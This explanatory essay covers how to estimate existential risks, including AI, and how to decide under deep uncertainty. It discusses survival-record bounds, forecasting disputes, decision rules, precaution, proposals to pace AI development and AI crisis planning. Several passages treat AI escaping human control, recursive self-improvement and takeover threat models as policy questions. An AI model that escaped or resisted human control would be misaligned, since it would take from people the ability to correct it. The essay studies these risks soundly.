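Asteroids are only one natural danger, and any list of dangers may leave something out. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, did without a list. They asked how high the total natural risk could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has already lasted at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction is a small constant *μ*, the probability of surviving *t* years is

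P(survival) = *e*^(−*μt*).

If *μ* is 1 in 14,000 and *t* is 200,000 years, the exponent is −14.3, and the probability that a species survives as long as ours has is about 0.6 in a million. The evidence against lower rates is weaker, since at 1 in 87,000 a year, one species in ten would last this long. The genus *Homo* has survived for about two million years, and a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 would give it a one in ten chance of doing so.

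These are probabilities of the record given the rate. The probability of the rate given the record also depends on how plausible each rate seemed beforehand, and someone who began almost certain of a high rate could still believe in it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence. They also specified that their bound would be undermined by a natural cause of extinction that strikes more often than the bound allows. Typical mammal extinction rates and the frequency of mass extinctions are both well below the bound. Very large volcanic eruptions come closest to being such a cause. One estimate puts them at one every 17,000 years, but people survived the most severe eruption of the past two million years, which happened 74,000 years ago.

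### What survivors can learn from their own past

The survival record appears to be biased, because observers will always find that their species has survived, however dangerous its past was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this observation selection effect makes people systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that could have wiped them out.

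In one of their examples, each period brings a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and an eruption kills everyone nine times out of ten. Humanity survives a period either because nothing erupts (probability 0.5) or because it survives an eruption (0.05). Survivors will therefore find eruptions in about 0.05 / 0.55, or one in eleven, of past periods, although the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

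Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that survivors should correct their estimate upwards, because their survival is itself evidence of a low rate. Life would get through 20 such periods only about six times in a million at the higher rate, but about 18% of the time if eruptions came in one period out of eleven. The long survival therefore makes a low rate far more likely before anyone looks at the eruption record, and this exactly offsets the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Thomas imagines a Martian, whose existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes, studying the same record. The Martian would take the observed frequency at face value, and Thomas argues that people on Earth should too, because they know everything relevant that the Martian knows.

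Thomas acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether people may reason as the Martian does, but the dispute matters little for the survival bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to correct for selection by supposing that a species needs a random length of time before it can study its past. If the extinction rate were high, the few species that reached that point would have done so quickly and would see a short history behind them, so a long history is still evidence against a high rate. In the researchers' simplest model, the correction loosens the strictest bound by a factor of about 1.2 at most. The record would be worthless only if observers always needed almost exactly 200,000 years to appear, which the researchers find implausible. Thomas thinks no correction is needed.

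A much more serious limit is that the bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. Even if they carried a 1% chance of extinction every year, humanity would have had a 45% chance of surviving until now, so its survival is very weak evidence about the size of that risk. Humanity has no record of surviving alongside AI systems that could overpower it.

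### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord listed risks with and without such records in one table. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 1,000,000 from an asteroid or comet, 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together, and 1 in 10 from AI whose aims conflict with ours. He warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

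Anyone can roughly reproduce the asteroid figure from public data. Asteroids wider than 1 km strike about once in 500,000 years, a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. About 5% of them remain undiscovered and the others are on safe paths, so the chance for the coming century is about 1 in 90,000. If one such impact in ten permanently ruined humanity's prospects, the risk would be close to one in a million. That last step is a judgement, but most of the estimate comes from observation. The figure for all natural risks is likewise close to the limit set by the two-million-year record of *Homo*.

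No comparable evidence supports the AI figure. In a 2020 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord estimated about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and about a 20% chance that they then fail to stay in charge of their future, which together give 10%. Surveys of AI researchers informed the 50%. The 20% came from Ord's judgement of how hard it would be to give such systems the right aims and how people would respond. That 20% is a credence, and another careful reader of the same arguments could arrive at 2% or 60%.

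In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since the book and the risk from nuclear war had risen. He thought some changes in AI had raised the risk and others had lowered it. Language models had displaced the game-playing agents that worried researchers when he wrote the book, companies were racing one another, and governments had started to pay attention.

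### Numbers without a reference class

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use figures like Ord's. Their paper *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) describes the ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as the accidents of drivers in the same city. An astronomer can use a tested model of a physical system. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a set of similar past cases nor a tested model. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but these provide little evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

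That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) tried to persuade one another about catastrophic risks. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the experts put it at 12% or more. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others, whereas a few nights of telescope observations had settled the question of 2024 YR4 for everybody.

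Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record would not justify trusting these numbers, because ordinary forecasting scores barely penalize overestimating the chance of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two predict different sets of events, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Comparing them on the same questions would take far fewer, but a rough calculation still gives about 100,000, more than any human forecaster has answered.

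They also suspect that the estimates are too high. Worried people are more likely to join the field, and a common scoring rule gives an unlimited penalty to forecasters who call something impossible if it then happens. They conclude that uncertain forecasters do best to report the high end of their range. This is only partly a bias, because someone who finds a risk of 1% and a risk of one in a million equally plausible should report the average, about 0.5%. That figure is near the high end of the range and is the right one for weighing expected losses.

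The usual reply is that decisions imply a probability even when nobody states one. If a government turns down a precaution that is certain to work and would cost a thousandth of the loss it prevents, it is acting as though the probability of disaster were below 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a range of estimates, but choosing a range that leaves out 10% is also a judgement about probability.

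The reply is correct, but it proves less than forecasters sometimes suggest. A decision shows only whether the decision-maker's implied probability is above or below a threshold. The reply gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 10% to one of 1%. It also doesn't answer the political objection that governments owe an explanation to the people burdened by a restriction, and a respected philosopher's opinion would be a poor explanation. Ord's number is useful because it states his view precisely enough for others to criticize, and his two factors give them specific claims to dispute.

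### The record of AI forecasts

People have now made enough predictions about AI to compare with events. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but they had scored 94% by September.

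The results bear on the first of Ord's two factors, the chance that people build something more intelligent than themselves this century. They don't establish that the superforecasters' low figure for extinction is also wrong, or that the experts' higher one is closer to the truth. Anyone whose low estimate of extinction depended on slow progress should raise it, but how far depends on the other factor. Suppose a forecaster had reached 0.38% by multiplying a 20% chance of such AI by a 1.9% chance that it would then kill everyone. Raising the 20% to 90% brings the total to 1.7%, which is more than four times higher but still far below Ord's 10%.

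Todd's results also include fewer independent successes and failures than they appear to, because revenue and benchmark scores rose together in a single boom. A forecaster who guessed the boom's speed correctly would have done well on nearly all the questions, possibly through a single lucky guess.

Skill at such questions, however great, does not show whether the 1.9% or Ord's 20% is right. Those figures concern what very capable systems would do and whether people could stop them, and a forecaster can be right about every benchmark but badly wrong about both. The company leaders who came closest on the pace of progress have shown that they understand how fast AI improves, but their record gives no particular reason to trust what they say about whether it will be safe.

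## Rules for acting when probabilities are unreliable

A government that has to decide this year whether a company may train a more powerful AI system can't wait for forecasters to agree on the odds. Decision theorists have proposed rules that rely less on probabilities or ignore them. An invented example shows how the rules differ. A society can proceed with a new technology, test it first, or abstain. The payoffs are in arbitrary units, with −1,000 representing an existential catastrophe.

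| | Technology is safe | Fault that tests would find | Fault that tests would miss | Disaster only the technology would avert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Test first | 90 | 80 | −1,000 | 90 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |

If we leave out the last column for now and give the other three probabilities of 94.9%, 5% and 0.1%, the expected value of testing (its average payoff weighted by probability) is 0.949 × 90 + 0.05 × 80 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 88.4. The expected value of proceeding is 43.9 and that of abstaining is 0, so testing has the highest expected value.

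Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Abstaining can't do worse than 0, while the other two options can end at −1,000. Maximin therefore favours abstaining, even if the chance of an undetected fault were one in a trillion.

Another rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between an option's payoff in a given state of the world and the best payoff available in that state. If the technology is safe, abstaining has a regret of 100. If it has a fault that tests would miss, testing has a regret of 1,000. The largest regrets are 1,080 for proceeding, 1,000 for testing and 100 for abstaining, so this rule also favours abstaining.

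The last column adds another possible state, perhaps a pandemic that nothing else could stop. This example assigns it a probability of 0.2% and lowers the probability of the safe state by the same amount.

| | Expected value | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 43.9 | −1,000 | 1,080 | 94.9% |
| Test first | 88.4 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
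| Abstain | −2 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 99.8% |

Every option can now end in catastrophe, so maximin ranks all three equally. Expected value and regret favour testing. So does maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

Small changes to the numbers can reverse most of these verdicts. If the loss from an undetected fault were 1,001, maximin would favour abstaining again. If the loss from the pandemic were 850, the regret rule would too. Maxipok would favour abstaining if the 0.1% and the 0.2% were swapped, and nobody can measure either figure. Expected value appears less sensitive only because the table makes catastrophe just ten times as bad as success is good. Without the pandemic, abstaining would beat testing if the loss from a catastrophe exceeded about 89,000.

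### The precautionary principle

Versions of the precautionary principle differ greatly in strength. One of the weakest is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It bars governments from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where serious or irreversible damage threatens. It settles little else, so someone applying it to the table could defend either testing or abstaining, but could not defend proceeding merely because nobody had proved that there was a fault.

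Stronger forms of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity. The usual example is the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998. If "proof" means certainty, nobody could meet this burden, because any safety argument might contain a mistake.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong forms of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including inaction. Keeping a new drug off the market spares some patients its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest. The table is consistent with this, since abstaining looked perfectly safe until the pandemic was added.

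The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting maximin to cases that meet three conditions, which he took from John Rawls. The people deciding must lack reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have possible outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner added that the outcomes considered must be realistic.

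AI meets the condition about probabilities fairly well, but it much less clearly meets the condition that people care little about the gains. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and someone with one of those diseases would not consider that a minor gain. The cautious option must also guarantee a tolerable outcome, and people dispute whether halting AI would do so.

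The philosopher Daniel Steel answered Sunstein with a requirement of proportionality in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). A precaution must be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle used to justify it must not also count against it. Among the precautions that pass, people should prefer the less costly. If a merely conceivable takeover is enough to justify banning AI, then a merely conceivable pandemic that AI would have stopped is enough to forbid the ban. Someone using Steel's method would therefore raise the standard of evidence for both harms equally until the principle no longer ruled out every option. This works well when only one of the harms has a plausible mechanism. With AI, serious people propose mechanisms for both harms, and they can't use Steel's test to decide which is better.

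Placing the burden of proof on AI companies is now a practical proposal. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) calls it safety-case-based pacing. A company would have to argue convincingly that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors were not convinced, the company would have to halt development until it had addressed their concerns.

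Westover supports slowing down but opposes doing it by requiring proof of safety. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies would probably carry on as before with the auditors' approval. Sunstein had the opposite worry, that a strict burden of proof would block everything. Both could be right, because when nobody knows what would count as proof, the outcome depends on the auditors' temperament.

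### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's own proposals resemble the "test first" row. In the September essay he wrote that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it deprives humanity of the benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined principles for American legislation. Under these, companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators inside the companies would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training or release that posed an unacceptable risk.

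The most novel element of Amodei's plan is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors' capabilities. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, which helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

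Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how long each measure would delay AI development. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout, and the delayed training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. They also count only calendar time, so they leave out the value of the 18,000 repairs.

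The mathematician Olle Häggström wants a complete halt. After the September essay, he compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to about 50. After reading the 14-day offer, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

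Amodei opposes a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He also rejects the view that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, since developers' choices change the odds. This is a fair criticism of the payoff table, which treats the chance of a fault that tests would miss as given, although better tests would lower it. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that the right choices can make the risks very small, and on that point the critics have the stronger argument. Testing is the best option in the table only if tests miss few faults or abstaining carries a large danger of its own.

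Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an agreement with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing the race. He therefore also takes the danger in the last column seriously. He and Amodei disagree about how much a pause would add to that danger, and about whether a year or two of extra care is enough to make a superintelligent system safe.

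Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules. Liability can't do much to prevent extinction, because it gives companies a reason to be careful only about harms that leave someone to sue them. He agrees that liability is not enough by itself. Legislation in the United States has largely stalled, but Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

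### Planning for many futures at once

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation set out a method for it, robust decision-making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Planners list their options and test each one against many plausible futures, usually on a computer. They look for the conditions under which an option fails, revise the option to cope with them, and test it again. They also choose signs to watch for and decide in advance which ones would trigger a change of plan. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes this as a shift from asking what will happen to asking which actions hold up across many futures.

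The payoff table can serve as a toy version if we leave out the pandemic and vary the probabilities. If the chance of an undetected fault is 0.1%, testing beats proceeding whenever the chance of a detectable fault is above about 0.9%. If the chance of a detectable fault is 5%, testing beats abstaining as long as the chance of an undetected one is below about 8%. People who disagree widely about the odds can therefore agree that testing fails in one kind of future, where tests miss many faults. They could then revise the plan, perhaps by releasing the technology in stages so that a missed fault does less damage. They could also agree to stop if faults kept turning up in systems that had passed.

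Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, apply these ideas to governments facing an AI emergency. As a warning, they cite Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate spread by people without symptoms, which occurred with COVID-19.

Their scenarios cover loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only futures that seemed likely, they described each class by three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario to fit every combination. For loss of control, one feature was whether AI had already begun to improve itself. For each capability a government might need, such as cutting off a model's deployment, they then judged whether it would help in each scenario, whether anything could replace it, and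 whether officials could improvise it in time.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly all of the several decision rules compared on the resulting grid. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment qualified in 32%. All but one of the abilities generally needed advance preparation.

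If most rules give the same ranking, a government can begin before anyone settles which rule is right. But Mengesha and colleagues rightly treat their ranking as tentative, because they rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. The ranking also depends on judgement even when the scenarios are unweighted, because someone has to choose which scenarios to include in the library. For example, 12 of the 15 scenarios that American emergency planners once used for a similar exercise involved terrorism. The study also sets no triggers for action, so a government could use it to decide what to prepare but not when to act.

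Triggers are the hard part when failure is irreversible. A society that has permanently lost control of AI cannot revise its plan the way a Dutch water authority that has underestimated sea-level rise can raise its dykes after a bad winter. Mengesha argues that growing severity and shrinking response times make learning by doing undesirable or infeasible for AI, though earlier safety regimes relied on it.

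Adaptation can still work if the trigger depends on something people can observe well before the irreversible step. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months and a government needs eight months to respond. The ability will quadruple in that time, so the trigger has to be set at a quarter of the dangerous level or lower. Westover makes the same point with a driver approaching a cliff, who may know exactly where the edge is and still brake too late. Nobody knows what level of AI ability is dangerous, and a trigger set early enough to be safe will often look like a false alarm. False alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standard.

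Companies can also abandon triggers. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the current version of Anthropic's safety policy makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest why. When players do not know where a catastrophic threshold lies, they contribute too little to avoid it, even though they all want to, because each expects the others to hold back.

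### The case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would rely less on stopping a dangerous model at the right moment. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by the technology. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so no government or company can count on keeping them from people who would misuse them. They therefore want a broad set of defences, and giving AI the right aims is only one of them. They consider resilience, a society's capacity to absorb damage and recover, the most neglected of these defences and think it should become central.

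Building resilience requires neither a forecast nor agreement about superintelligence. A hospital that can run without its computers is better off whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign army or a runaway AI. In the payoff table, resilience reduces the loss from a fault that tests would miss. Once that loss is below 100, even the rule of least maximum regret favours testing over abstaining, with or without the pandemic.

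Nobody recovers from extinction, so resilience can reduce that risk only by keeping smaller failures from growing into it. How often it could do so depends on how fast AI improves. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Institutions have time to adapt if that gap lasts, but a defence that takes years to build may come too late if AI learns to do open-ended research too. Mengesha, who also wants more capacity to respond, concedes that prevention still comes first in expected-value calculations about existential risk.

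### Maxipok and its critics

Bostrom's maxipok rule gives avoiding existential catastrophe priority over every other goal. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) derives it from the argument that a civilisation spreading through space could support enormous numbers of lives for billions of years. Even a very long delay would lose only a small share of that, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify putting off space settlement by more than ten million years. Bostrom meant the rule for people who want to do good impartially, and in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) he called it a rule of thumb at best, since people have other moral ends as well.

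Bostrom also distinguished maxipok from maximin. People can never eliminate every risk of extinction, so every option has the same worst case. Someone who followed maximin would then have to pick whatever was best on the assumption that humanity was about to go extinct, which Bostrom thought would mean throwing a party. Maxipok avoids this tie by comparing how likely catastrophe is under each option, so it needs probabilities, or at least a ranking of them. A reader of *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of a critique of the rule, objected that nobody knows whether slowing AI down or pressing on with it reduces the risk. People who share maxipok's goal can still disagree completely about how to reach it.

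A common worry is that tiny probabilities of vast stakes will dominate every choice. Bostrom calculated that if the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, then cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives on average. By that reasoning, anyone could justify giving up any ordinary good by positing a large enough future. Maxipok gives equally extreme results without multiplying probabilities by stakes. It would favour a precaution that cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.0999%, even if the precaution gave up all the technology's benefits. On the table's payoffs, that precaution would gain 0.001 and lose about 89.

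One way to keep tiny probabilities of enormous benefits from dictating decisions is to put an upper limit on how good a future can be. For any given sacrifice, there is then a probability of success so small that no possible benefit could justify making it. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) show in *Beyond Existential Risk* that such a limit would make what people ought to do today depend on how well things went in ancient societies or on distant planets, because those would already have used up part of the limit. A more practical answer is that a claim to have cut a risk by a millionth of a percentage point is no better founded than a fear that dropping a pencil will cause a catastrophe. The case for caution about AI does not rest on such small numbers, since even the superforecasters' estimate of the risk is far larger.

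MacAskill and Assadi attack maxipok from another side. Bostrom had acknowledged that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. They deny that futures divide so neatly. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if people avoid it. An action *x* improves on a baseline *b* by

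(*Pₓ* − *P_b*) × *K_b* + *Pₓ* × (*Kₓ* − *K_b*).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making a surviving future better. Maxipok includes only the first.

In one example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons pose a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian control and the loss of diversity would permanently lower the value of the future by 5%. If the future is otherwise worth 100, removing the risk adds 1 in expected value and the lower quality subtracts 5, for a net loss of 4. Maxipok still favours the world government because it reduces the risk of extinction.

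The example depends on the invented 5%. With a loss of half a percent, maxipok would have given the right answer. If the authoritarian control were bad enough to destroy most of humanity's potential, it would be an existential catastrophe, and maxipok would count against it. The rule gives the wrong answer when the damage is lasting but moderate.

Its defenders could reply that such damage is rare, because any civilisation good enough to survive will eventually reach a nearly best outcome. MacAskill and Assadi offer the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care. Groups with different values might also divide up space, and the future would then be only partly good, depending on how much each group held. Defenders could also argue that moderate damage fades over time and only catastrophe lasts. MacAskill and Assadi respond that advanced AI could enforce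 a constitution indefinitely by keeping exact copies of itself and checking them for drift.

None of this shows that moderate, permanent changes are likely, but maxipok is sound only if they are negligible, which is a strong claim about the next billion years. The difference would matter if the surest way to prevent an AI catastrophe were to put one company or government in charge of the technology. A follower of maxipok would have to support that, unless the monopoly itself threatened catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi would also consider how those in charge might shape the future, and they recommend spreading power more widely.
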